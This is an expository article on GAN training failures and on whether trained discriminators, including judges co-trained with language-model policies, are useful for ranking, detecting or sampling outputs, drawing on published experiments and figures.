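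Training can also stall because the discriminator is too good. The alternative loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended strengthens the gradient at the discriminator's raw output, but that gradient still has to pass back through the discriminator to the pixels. If the discriminator gives all generated images the same very low output, changing a pixel doesn't change that output, so the generator gets no gradient to learn from. The discriminator also can't be used to choose the best generated images, because it scores them all the same, even though it correctly recognises them as generated.

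The third common failure is cycling. In the earlier example with two outcomes, the updated discriminator always favours the outcome the generator has stopped producing, so the generator can switch from all Bs to all As and back, covering only half the data at any moment.

### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) showed that cycling can occur in about the simplest GAN possible. In this "Dirac-GAN", every real data point is the number 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and gives any number x the raw score ψx, where a higher score means "more real". The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator's output is correct and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

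With a linear loss, the discriminator tries to maximise the real score minus the generated score, which is 0 − ψθ, and the generator tries to maximise ψθ. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are

θ′ = θ + hψ
ψ′ = ψ − hθ

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

θ′² + ψ′² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + h²), wherever training starts. When h is 0.1, the factor is about 1.005, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. The table shows a run that starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, and a second run that adds the gradient penalty described below.

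| Step | θ, no penalty | ψ, no penalty | θ, with penalty | ψ, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 0.32 | −0.54 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Without the penalty, the generator almost matches the data after 16 steps. But the discriminator's slope is close to its steepest then, so the generator overshoots. The slope begins to flatten only after the generator has passed the data. After 63 steps, the generator has completed a full cycle and is further from the data than when it started.

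Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps gives a growth factor of 1.28 instead of 1.64, and with infinitely small steps the path is a circle. Mescheder and colleagues also tried updating the two models in turn, which is closer to normal practice, and training settled into stable cycles around the solution. The original GAN loss has the same problem, but near the solution the spiral grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.00125 per step.

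If the unpenalised run stopped at step 16, the generator would be nearly perfect but the discriminator would be badly misleading. With ψ at −1.08, the discriminator gives −5 a score of 5.4 and the true value, 0, a score of 0. Its strong signal comes from a correction the generator has already made, so using the discriminator to select outputs would make them worse.

The gradient penalty discourages steep slopes. In the Dirac-GAN it subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, where γ sets its strength, and the discriminator's update becomes

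ψ′ = ψ − hθ − hγψ

With γ at 1 and h at 0.1, the distance from the solution is now multiplied by about 0.954 per step on average, and less than 1% of it remains after 100 steps. The generator still overshoots, but not by much, because the slope is only −0.34 when it reaches the correct value at about step 23.

For real GANs, the penalty is the squared gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. R1 averages it over real images, and R2 over generated ones. Photographs occupy only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values, and the ordinary loss does not push the discriminator to be flat in directions that lead off the sheet. Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution and the generator can match the data. They also trained GANs on ImageNet and on high-resolution faces, where training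 quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but stayed stable with R1.

The R1 and R2 penalties work by pushing the discriminator towards a constant output. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, runs with these penalties ended with discriminators that were zero everywhere near the data, while runs without a penalty ended with discriminators that were not flat. Penalties that stabilise training may therefore leave less in the discriminator to reuse, at least when the generator gets close to the data.

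### Collapse at scale, and a more stable recipe

The best-documented large failures come from BigGAN (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*). Brock and colleagues trained models on ImageNet that were two to four times as large as earlier ones, with batches up to eight times as large. The larger batches alone raised the Inception Score from 52.5 to 76.9, and making the networks 50% wider raised it to 93.0.

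The larger runs also collapsed. With batches of up to 1,024 images, training remained stable for a million iterations. With 2,048 it collapsed after 732,000, and the wider networks collapsed after only about 295,000. Further changes to the design improved the scores again but made training collapse earlier, after 150,000 to 185,000 iterations. Brock and colleagues accepted the collapse and reported scores from checkpoints saved just before it.

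"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" looked for a cause of training collapse in the networks' weights. In a few of the generator's layers, the largest singular value (the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input) grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Limiting those values stopped the explosion but not the collapse, so the growth was at most part of the cause.

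BigGAN's discriminator loss approached zero during training, then jumped sharply at collapse. The model used a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every real image scores above 1 and every generated image below −1. A near-zero loss therefore means that the discriminator was separating nearly all its training images from the generated ones, whereas ideally it would end training unable to tell them apart. Brock and colleagues also found that the discriminator had memorised its training images, so the low loss is little evidence that it had learned to judge realism or would be worth keeping.

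When Brock and colleagues added an R1 penalty at the usual strength of 10, training became stable but the Inception Score fell by 45%. At a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20%. Other ways of restraining the discriminator also improved stability but lowered the score. They concluded that instability arises from the interaction of the generator and discriminator, and that stopping training early was better than accepting the lower scores that came with full stability.

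Seven years later, Huang and colleagues argued that this trade-off isn't inherent to GANs. Their model, R3GAN, combines the relativistic loss with both R1 and R2. They first tested the combination on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits. There are 1,000 possible combinations, so missing modes are easy to count. With R1 alone, training diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss, whatever the strength of the penalty. With R1 and R2 together, training with the ordinary loss was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations. With the relativistic loss, it produced all of them.

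In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images. R1 penalises the gradient only on real images, so early in training, when real and generated images are far apart, it has little effect on the gradients that train the generator. This doesn't quite fit the earlier results, in which R1 alone stabilised BigGAN and the networks of Mescheder and colleagues. But BigGAN also limited the steepness of each layer by other means, so R1 may be enough in some designs and not in others.

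On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. The new loss accounts for only part of the improvement. In shorter runs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and a version without its special tricks scored 12.46. Adding the new loss lowered that to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the networks. That is plausible, but they didn't try the modern networks with the old loss.

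R3GAN still misses some of the data's variety. Its recall, a measure of how much of the real data the generator covers, was 0.59 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. BigGAN-deep, a later version of BigGAN, scored 0.48, and many diffusion models score about 0.63. Huang and colleagues haven't tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on large text-to-image tasks. BigGAN's collapses happened at 128 × 128 pixels, so it is unclear whether R3GAN's recipe would have prevented them.

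### Discriminators for language models

Developers usually freeze the judge when training a language model, but this causes other problems. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists overoptimisation, degenerate text and mode collapse as known results of optimising a reward model without restraint. Theory predicts collapse when there is no KL penalty. Several groups have instead trained the judge alongside the policy, as in a GAN, and three of them compared this with a frozen judge.

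The clearest failure of a frozen judge appears in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only the text of its answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added score output, and it learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's for the same prompt. The student's reward is the discriminator's score for its answer, and both models keep training.

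In the frozen version, the student first trained for one pass through the data by ordinary imitation. A discriminator then trained for two passes on that student's answers, after which it was frozen and served as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began writing excessively long answers, up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat averaged 329 on the main test set. With a co-trained discriminator, training was stable for thousands of steps.

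This discriminator had trained on answers from the student it would judge, so it was up to date when reinforcement learning began. It failed because the student's answers then drifted away from those it had trained on. The KL penalty did little to prevent this, since its coefficient was only 0.001. Ye and colleagues show the failure as a curve of answer lengths and give no quality score for the frozen run, so the effect on quality is unknown. Co-training didn't eliminate the drift either. The 7-billion-parameter student's answers grew from an average of 345 tokens to 414, and Ye and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report only from those with acceptable answer lengths.

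A frozen judge did much better in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025). Their discriminator reads a mathematical solution in slices of about 320 tokens and marks each slice sound or unsound. The policy's reward is the share of sound slices plus a point for a correct final answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with 30 problems a year.

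| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final-answer reward only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an off-the-shelf judge, frozen | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With their fine-tuned judge, frozen | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With their fine-tuned judge, co-trained | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The frozen judge gave about half the benefit of the co-trained one, and training did not collapse. The co-trained judge scored 2.7 points more than the frozen one in one year and 2.3 more in the other. Each gain is less than one problem per paper, although Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 attempts to reduce the noise. The co-trained judge also practised telling the policy's slices from reference solutions and learned from whether the policy's final answers were correct, so some of the gain may come from better training and not from tracking the policy.

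One collapse comes from Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They asked a model to write credible research abstracts without telling it that the real examples all came from biomedicine. The only reward was the probability that an abstract was real, as estimated by a co-trained judge, Qwen3-14B. Nearly all the model's abstracts became biomedical. The abstracts' variety fell at first, then returned to about its original level.

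A comparison run used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge. Haiku was given a generated abstract and a real one, was told in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical, and had to pick the real one. The reward rose steadily, but the generated abstracts never became reliably biomedical. By the end, 125 of the 128 sampled were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

A co-trained judge penalises that kind of repetition because it learns how common each topic is. If one real abstract in a thousand covers oysters and microplastics but 98% of the generated ones do, the ideal discriminator gives the topic a score of about 0.1%. A frozen judge gives the hundredth oyster abstract the same reward as the first. The experiment shows that one particular frozen judge failed badly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing because the two judges also differed in other ways. They were different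 models that gave different kinds of reward, and one was trained on the real abstracts while the other was only prompted.

These results fit those of Hong and colleagues, who ruined a small Llama model by training it against a frozen verifier but improved it when they updated the verifier. In the three bad outcomes, the learned judge was the main or only source of reward. In the run by Liu and colleagues, half of the maximum reward came from checking the final answer, and a policy can't raise that half by writing longer or odder text. That might explain why their frozen judge did no harm, but their run also lasted only 400 steps, and no one has varied only the judge's share of the reward.

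Co-training brings back the GAN problem of balancing the two models. A policy gets no pixel gradients, but a judge that is too strong can give every response in a group nearly the same low score, leaving GRPO little to distinguish them. Bou and colleagues skip the judge's updates whenever its recent accuracy gets too high. A weak judge is also a problem. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's initial training, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test set, compared with 50.8 with that training and 49.2 with plain imitation.

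Ye and colleagues found that a discriminator larger than the student made results slightly worse, but Bou and colleagues got much better results with larger judges. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown-Code, accuracy rose from 72% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 88% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Skipping updates may be what keeps a large judge from overwhelming the policy, though neither group tested this.

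### What the judge's accuracy reveals when training stops

All three groups evaluated the trained policy on its own, without using the final judge to choose among several answers to the same prompt, so these experiments can't show whether keeping the judge would improve outputs. They can still show whether the judge provided a signal when training stopped. Researchers usually assess this by measuring how accurately the judge distinguishes reference answers from generated ones, but this accuracy is easy to misinterpret.

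Bou and colleagues also trained a model to multiply four-digit numbers, again with the judge's score as the only reward. The model reached 94.9% accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, about the same as the 93.8% reached with an exact checker. By then the judge's own accuracy was close to 50%, which looks like the uninformative discriminator of GAN theory.

But each multiplication has only one correct answer, so about 95% of the model's answers were identical to the reference answers, and no judge could tell those apart. Given equal numbers of model and reference answers, a judge that caught every wrong answer and labeled every correct one as a reference answer would be right only 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The formula for the best discriminator gives a correct answer a score of 0.51 and a wrong one 0. The real judge was not perfect, but it gave lower scores to answers with larger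 errors, so it had kept some information about correctness.

High accuracy can also mislead. On Countdown-Code, where the task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, the judge stayed well above chance throughout training. Many different expressions can be correct, and Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge may partly have been recognising which correct solutions the model preferred. It could do this without being any better at finding mistakes.

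The judge's accuracy also changes during training. In the group's largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. The judge's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell as the model found something that fooled it, then recovered as the judge adapted. Its accuracy on older abstracts stayed high because the group kept mixing them into its training data. A judge saved at a low point would detect the model's old habits but miss its newest one, which is the one users of the finished model would encounter.

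*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a similar precaution against cycling and forgetting, in which half of the discriminator's generated examples are recent and half come from earlier in training. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass a separate program's correctness check. This makes sense during training, when the discriminator's score counts only for correct answers. But a developer who later used the discriminator without the program would have a judge never trained to reject wrong answers.

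## Tests on finished discriminators: what they know

A discriminator's accuracy during training depends partly on how good its generator is at the time. To find out what a discriminator has learned, researchers can save it and test it on images it never trained on, such as new photographs, damaged photographs or the output of other generators. The choice of test matters because a discriminator that does badly on new photographs may still rank generators well.

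### New photographs

Brock and colleagues took discriminators from BigGAN runs that had not yet collapsed and had them label ImageNet photographs as real or generated. The discriminators were right more than 98% of the time on the training set, but only 50–55% of the time on the validation set, which contains similar photographs that BigGAN had not trained on. The validation result held for every regularisation method they tried. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator memorises its training set. They did not consider this a fault, since its role is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise.

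Every image in this test seems to have been a real photograph. A discriminator that could recognise realistic images in general would have scored close to 100% on both the training and validation sets, while one that accepted only the photographs it had memorised would have scored close to 0% on the validation set. The actual validation score was about halfway between. Brock and colleagues compare it to random guessing, an odd baseline when "real" is always the right answer.

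It is unclear how often the same discriminators accepted generated images, but their near-zero loss late in training suggests that they rarely did. If the rate was 2%, they accepted new photographs about 25 times as often as generated images, and would have been right about 74% of the time on an even mix. They would then have learned something real about how photographs differ from BigGAN's output, though much less than the 98% suggests.

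The paper describes the test only briefly, however, so the 50–55% could conceivably refer to an even mix of photographs and generated images. In that case, a discriminator that caught 98% of the generated images would have accepted only 2–12% of the new photographs, rejecting nearly everything it hadn't memorised. Either way, it would make a poor checker, because it would reject about half or more of all genuine photographs.

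The halfway result also puzzled people on the discussion forum LessWrong. One user had expected a memorising discriminator to score about 0%, and wondered whether 50% meant that it generalised surprisingly well. Someone replied that 50% on a two-way choice is a coin flip. The first user eventually came to think that the network behaves nonsensically on anything other than training photographs and generated images. That doesn't explain the even split, since such a network could just as easily accept 20% or 80%. The hinge loss may be part of the reason, because an image that resembles both the training photographs and the generated images could score anywhere between 1 and −1, on either side of the cut-off at 0.

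Another experiment by Brock and colleagues shows how wrong the scores can be. They froze a discriminator before its run collapsed and kept training the generator. The generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. Under the hinge loss, a generated image that scores above −1 adds 1 plus its score to the loss, so the discriminator must have scored the ruined images at around 300. A real photograph needs a score of only 1 to add nothing to the loss.

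In the LessWrong discussion, gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has worked on training GANs, suggested an explanation that he admitted was hand-waving: the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph. Training moves the generator's images toward the photographs, but the discriminator keeps pushing them away, so the images move around among the photographs and the generator learns to make new ones as a side effect. This would explain how a memorising discriminator could train a generator that doesn't copy, and Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN's images looked clearly different from the most similar training photographs. The discriminator would presumably accept a new photograph if it were close enough to a memorised one.

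A much larger dataset would make a good test of the memorisation theory. BigGAN was also trained on 292 million images from JFT-300M, and training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. At 2,048 images per step, 500,000 steps would go through those images only about three and a half times, which leaves little opportunity to memorise them. If the discriminator from that run accepted most new photographs, that would suggest memorisation results from having too little data. gwern doubted that anyone had run this test.

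### Ranking images by score

Before that discussion, gwern had used trained discriminators to rank real images. The lowest scores often went to bad images, such as badly cropped faces, but some very odd images scored highest, and he took the strange rankings as a sign of memorisation. He later added a correction saying that someone had told him his code was wrong and that the ranking worked much better once fixed, although it still didn't really match realism.

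This informal report gives no numbers, so it can't settle much. But odd images at the top of the ranking aren't necessarily evidence of memorisation. Suppose one in 1,000 real images in a collection of faces is a full-length figure included by mistake, and the generator makes such a figure once in 100,000 images. The formula for the best discriminator gives the figure a score of 0.99, but gives only 0.5 to a flawless face of a kind that the generator makes as often as it appears in the data. The discriminator would be right to rank the figure first, because its score reflects the density ratio and not quality.

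Ranking real images is also a different task from choosing among generated ones, which rejection sampling requires. A discriminator may have memorised every real image in its training set, but each generated image is new to it.

### Tournaments between generators and discriminators

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether discriminators can judge generators they never trained against. In each match, a discriminator labels a batch of one generator's images and a batch of real ones, and the generator gets a point for every mistake the discriminator makes. The real images prevent a discriminator from doing well by calling everything fake. A chess-style rating system then turns the results into a skill rating for each generator, with more credit for fooling a strong discriminator.

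The first tournament used 20 saved versions of a single GAN, which had trained on photographs of house numbers. The generator's skill rating rose during training and tracked a version of the Inception Score that used a digit classifier. In a second tournament, the GAN had trained on 70,000 hand-drawn apples. This time, the digit classifier gave its best score to the untrained generator, and the Fréchet distance, calculated from the same classifier's features, stopped improving after 1,300 steps. The skill rating kept rising, and the experimenters thought the drawings kept improving too. Saved discriminators may therefore be most useful for measuring progress when nobody has a good classifier for that kind of image.

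The largest tournament had six models and 60 saved discriminators, which came from three of the models. One of the other three was PixelCNN++, a non-GAN model that builds images pixel by pixel. Its images tend to be blurry, while those of the weaker GANs tend to be wobbly, but the discriminators still gave it the same rank as the Fréchet distance did. The two methods disagreed about only one model, which the discriminators ranked first and the Fréchet distance placed behind two others. Olsson and colleagues thought the discriminators were right, but they based this on looking at the images and had an interest in promoting their own method.

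These results are compatible with BigGAN's memorisation, because ranking generators is much easier than judging single images. If a discriminator accepts 10% of one generator's images and 20% of another's, and it sees one image from each, it will reject both 72% of the time. Over 1,000 images from each, it will accept about 100 and 200, which is an obvious difference. The tournaments also averaged over many discriminators, and the GANs in the largest tournament were trained with random noise added to every image, which probably made memorising harder.

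The discriminators were worse at measuring how far generated images were from real ones. In the largest tournament, real images received only a slightly higher rating than the best generator's images. Because the discriminators judged one image at a time, a generator that kept making very similar images could still get a high rating.

Olsson and colleagues also tested three GANs' discriminators on real photographs that they had damaged in various ways. GAN theory gives a discriminator no particular score for images unlike both the data and the generator's output, and the results here were erratic:

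- Blurring barely lowered the rating, perhaps because many of the original photographs were already blurred.
- Random noise lowered it drastically, but heavy noise did slightly less harm than moderate noise.
- A few small black rectangles lowered it more than covering most or all of the photograph did.

Someone checking images would want the opposite of that last result. A plausible cause of the strong reaction to noise is that generators often produce noisy images early in training, so the discriminators had learned to detect that fault. They had not encountered black rectangles in training.

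### What discriminators forget

A discriminator that could detect a fault earlier in training may no longer detect it at the end. Olsson and colleagues saw this in a simple task where the generator imitated a Gaussian distribution. The generator had mastered the task after 8,000 steps. GAN theory predicts that a discriminator can't fault a perfect generator, but discriminators saved from then on also failed to give useful judgments of the much worse generators from earlier in the run.

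A variant called the Chekhov GAN avoided this loss by training each network against several past versions of its opponent, ten in this experiment. Its discriminators could still judge the earlier generators after their own generator had become nearly perfect.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) attributes the problem to discriminators normally training only on the generator's current images. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Once the discriminator has forgotten an old fault, the generator can produce it again. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) demonstrated the effect by training a network on a series of classification tasks. The network forgot a lot from one task to the next, even though the tasks were similar.

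Discriminators can also forget what they learned about real images. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) measured how well a discriminator's features separated different classes of image during training. The class information first increased and then declined, and the decline coincided with unstable training. A discriminator is trained to detect generated images, so it needs features that distinguish cats from dogs only while they help with that task. When the discriminator also had to learn a side task based on rotated images, it kept the class information.

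Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, connect forgetting to the shape of the discriminator's scores. When a GAN reached a good equilibrium in their experiments, the scores formed a wide peak around each training example, so small changes to a real image lowered its score gradually. Forgetting stopped the discriminator from forming these peaks, and training then failed to converge. The peaks resemble the fuzzy regions gwern proposed. They also suggest that how the discriminator scores images near each training example matters, not just whether it has memorised the example.

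An earlier discriminator from a run, or a collection of versions, may therefore be better to keep than the last one for judging a variety of generators. The last one has an advantage in finding faults in the finished generator because it trained on nearly the same output.

### Features beneath the score

A discriminator computes many internal features of an image before it reduces them to a single score, and those features might be useful even if the score isn't. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early success in classifying photographs with features from a discriminator. It also mentions the objection that a discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, not from each other.

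Their answer uses some linear algebra. The last layer of the discriminator multiplies the features f(x) by a matrix A to get a raw score, Af(x). If every real image gets the same score, the features of any real image can be written as

f(x) = c + n(x)

where c is the same for all real images and n(x) can vary but has no effect on the score, because An(x) = 0. For example, suppose there are only two features and the score is their sum. A cat with features (3, 1) and a dog with features (1, 3) both score 4, yet the features clearly distinguish them. With 128 features and one score, as in Mao and colleagues' own network, the features can vary in 127 independent directions without changing the score.

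This shows that a finished discriminator could hold useful information, but not that training puts any there. The argument also assumes that the generator and discriminator both reach their optimum at every step and that all real images get the same score. The second assumption failed for BigGAN, whose discriminator scored new photographs very differently from its training photographs.

Mao and colleagues compared a discriminator with a classifier in a GAN that had several generators. The discriminator learned to tell real images from generated ones, and the classifier learned to tell which generator an image came from. They then froze both networks and trained one new layer on top of each to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Both reached 95.9% accuracy when they shared all their feature layers, but when they shared none, the classifier's features gave 95.8% and the discriminator's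 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gap grew to 6.6 percentage points as the networks shared fewer layers.

The discriminator's features contained some useful information, but features from another network trained in the same GAN contained more. Mao and colleagues didn't include an untrained network in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 93.1% came from the discriminator's training. They still recommend discriminators when the available classifiers were trained on a very different task, though they didn't test such a case.

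### Flaws that only a new judge finds

A generator may also have flaws that its own discriminator never learned to detect. When Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's generator and kept training the discriminator, the discriminator's loss slowly fell towards zero. It may have been finding more flaws, or it could have memorised the training photographs and rejected everything else. A better test would be to train a new judge and try it on real images left out of its training.

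In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) trained several copies of each of two kinds of GAN from different random starting points. They froze the generators and trained a classifier from scratch to tell the generated images from real ones. They then tested the classifier on new real images and on images from generators not used in its training.

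A classifier trained on images from one small GAN that generated MNIST digits was already good at detecting images from other GANs of the same kind. For StyleGAN2, trained on the FFHQ faces, a classifier needed examples from several generators. After training on 15 of them, ResNet-50, a standard image network, caught 99.3% of the images from other StyleGAN2 generators. Independently trained generators therefore shared the flaws it relied on, and none of their discriminators had removed them.

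Pathak and Dufour next trained new generators that had to fool a frozen classifier as well as their own discriminator. The generator's loss became

−[log D(G(z)) + φ log C(G(z))]

where C is the classifier's estimate that an image is real and φ sets how much it counts. On MNIST, a high φ taught the generator to fool the classifier it trained against, but other classifiers trained in the same way still caught it. Raising φ further ruined the digits.

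With StyleGAN2, by contrast, the new generators learned early in training to fool the classifier, even with φ at only 0.001. They usually fooled other ResNet-50 classifiers too. But when Pathak and Dufour trained another set of classifiers on the new generators, those classifiers found new flaws. The table shows five rounds of this process, in which each generator had to fool one classifier from every earlier round. All the classifiers correctly classified at least 95% of new real images.

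| Round | Classifiers' detection rate, same round's images | Next round's images | First round's images | Generators' mean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 95.7% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 85.8% | not tested | 0.7% | 36.83 |

The FID hardly changed, and Pathak and Dufour saw no difference in the images. Training against a new judge had replaced one set of nearly invisible flaws with another. Detection rates fell in later rounds, which might mean that the flaws were becoming less consistent from one generator to the next, but five rounds are too few to tell whether that trend would continue.

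The last round's classifiers classified more than 99% of the first round's images as real, although the original classifiers had caught nearly all of them, so the newer classifiers weren't better in general. When each generator had to fool only the previous round's classifier, the generators alternated between two sets of flaws, much as small GANs cycle between outputs. A developer who wants to recognise images from a particular generator needs a classifier trained on that generator or very similar ones.

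A classifier's design also affects which flaws it finds. When generators could fool a ResNet-50 classifier, other ResNet-50 classifiers caught only 5% of their images, but Inception-v3, another standard network of similar size, caught 51%. MobileNetV2, which has about a tenth as many parameters, seemed to learn only some of the flaws, and which ones varied between copies. One generator trained to fool a single copy also fooled a second almost completely, while six other copies caught at least 98% of its images. A GAN's own discriminator presumably also misses some flaws that other classifiers would catch.

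Pathak and Dufour report results only for their new classifiers, so the original discriminators may have detected these flaws without getting the generator to fix them. For StyleGAN2, it seems more likely that the discriminator missed them. A very light extra penalty removed the flaws quickly, so a discriminator that already detected them clearly should have removed them too. On MNIST, the generator couldn't remove the flaws even when the classifier was weighted heavily, so the original discriminator might well have detected flaws that its generator couldn't fix.

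Neither kind of knowledge would necessarily help anyone choose better images. The image flaws in these experiments appear in most or all of a generator's output, so a judge that rejects one image for these flaws will reject nearly all the others. People usually can't see the flaws, either. A new classifier is useful for telling whether an image came from the generator, which is a narrower job than judging the image's quality.

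StyleGAN2's usual output may also be harder to detect than these experiments suggest. The generators' FID of about 37 is far worse than the 3.78 that Huang and colleagues give for StyleGAN2 on the same faces at 256 × 256 pixels. Calculating FID on fewer images could explain some of the difference, but the generators may have been weaker. On the other hand, Pathak and Dufour didn't use the truncation trick, which is commonly used to make images look better by avoiding extreme values of the input noise. With truncation, a classifier trained on one generator detected nearly all the images from the others.

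## Sampling experiments: the same generator with and without a discriminator

The most direct way to test whether a discriminator is worth keeping is to draw images from the same trained generator with and without the discriminator's help. Several groups did this between 2018 and 2021, and nearly all reported better images with it. But most retrained or adjusted the discriminator first, and when one group measured fidelity and variety separately on photographs, every gain in fidelity came with a loss of variety.

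### Rejection sampling step by step

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, by Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, relies on the link between a discriminator's score and the density ratio. A discriminator with the original GAN loss computes a raw score d(x), called a logit, and converts it into the probability D(x) = 1/(1 + e^−d(x)). If the discriminator is the best possible one, e^d(x) equals p_data(x)/p_gen(x). The ideal procedure is then:

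1. Find M, the largest density ratio of any image the generator can produce.
2. Draw an image and compute its density ratio, e^d(x).
3. Accept the image with probability e^d(x)/M, using a random number to decide.
4. After a rejection, draw again.

In the earlier 80/20 example, the density ratios were 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, so M is 2.5, and the procedure accepts an A with probability 0.25 and a B with probability 1. Out of 100 draws, it keeps 20 of the 80 As and all 20 Bs, which gives the correct 50/50 split but discards 60% of the draws.

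The procedure always keeps 1/M of the draws, where M is the largest ratio, so one image with an extreme ratio can make it slow. The earlier collection of faces included full-length figures that were 100 times as common in the data as in the generator's output. If that were the largest ratio, the procedure would keep only one draw in 100.

Nobody can compute M for a real generator. Azadi and colleagues estimated it as the highest ratio among 10,000 generated images and raised the estimate whenever a higher one turned up. On ImageNet, 98.9% of the images then had an acceptance probability below 0.0001, so the procedure would have rejected nearly everything. To avoid this, they added a constant, γ. If a is an image's original acceptance probability, the new one is

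σ(log(a/(1 − a)) − γ)

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. (The published formula also contains a tiny constant for numerical stability.) The change multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^−γ, so a negative γ lets more images through. For ImageNet, they set γ separately for each batch, at a level that gave the image at the 80th percentile a 50% chance of acceptance.

This makes the method usable, but the accepted samples no longer match the data exactly. In the two-outcome example, a γ of −1.1 triples the odds of accepting an A, raising the probability from 25% to 50%. The procedure now keeps 60% of the draws instead of 40%, but 67% of the accepted samples are A, which is less than halfway from the original 80% to the correct 50%.

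### What rejection sampling gained

The simplest test used points on a plane, with the data in 25 small round clusters arranged in a five-by-five grid. A generated point counted as good if it lay within four standard deviations of a cluster's centre. Rejection sampling raised the share of good points from 70% to 90%. The generator reached an average of 24.8 of the 25 clusters both with and without rejection sampling. This measure of variety is lenient, because a cluster counts as reached if it receives a single good point out of 10,000.

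Azadi and colleagues also tried discarding every point below a fixed cut-off, with the same overall acceptance rate. This lost five of the 25 clusters. When the discriminator had not received extra training after the generator was finished, nearly all the points that survived the cut-off were good, but they came from only four clusters. Best-of-n always takes the highest score, which is closer to this cut-off than to the random rule in step 3, so it should lose variety in a similar way.

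For ImageNet, they used the Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN), then the leading model for generating images of a requested class. They tested it as published and again after fine-tuning both networks at a thousandth of the original learning rate.

| Generator | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 52.34 | 18.21 |
| SAGAN with rejection sampling | 61.44 | 17.14 |
| Fine-tuned SAGAN | 62.36 | 14.79 |
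| Fine-tuned SAGAN with rejection sampling | 76.08 | 13.57 |

The paper's abstract gives the last FID as 13.75, probably with two digits swapped by mistake. Rejection sampling improved the fine-tuned model's Inception Score by 22% but its FID by only 7% or 8%, depending on which figure is correct. A filter that keeps only the most typical images of each class would produce this pattern, because the Inception Score doesn't penalise the lost variety.

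In the table, longer training through fine-tuning alone did slightly better than rejection sampling alone on the Inception Score and clearly better on FID, and it adds no computation per image. A developer who could do only one should have fine-tuned. BigGAN's larger training batches also gave a similar Inception Score (76.9) without a discriminator at sampling time.

Rejection sampling needed fairly few draws per accepted image compared with later methods. At the 90th percentile, a stricter setting than the 80th percentile used for the table, it kept 14% of the images. The 80th percentile must have kept more, so each accepted image took fewer than about seven draws. Beyond a certain point, rejecting more images no longer raised the Inception Score.

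### Why training had not already fixed the generator

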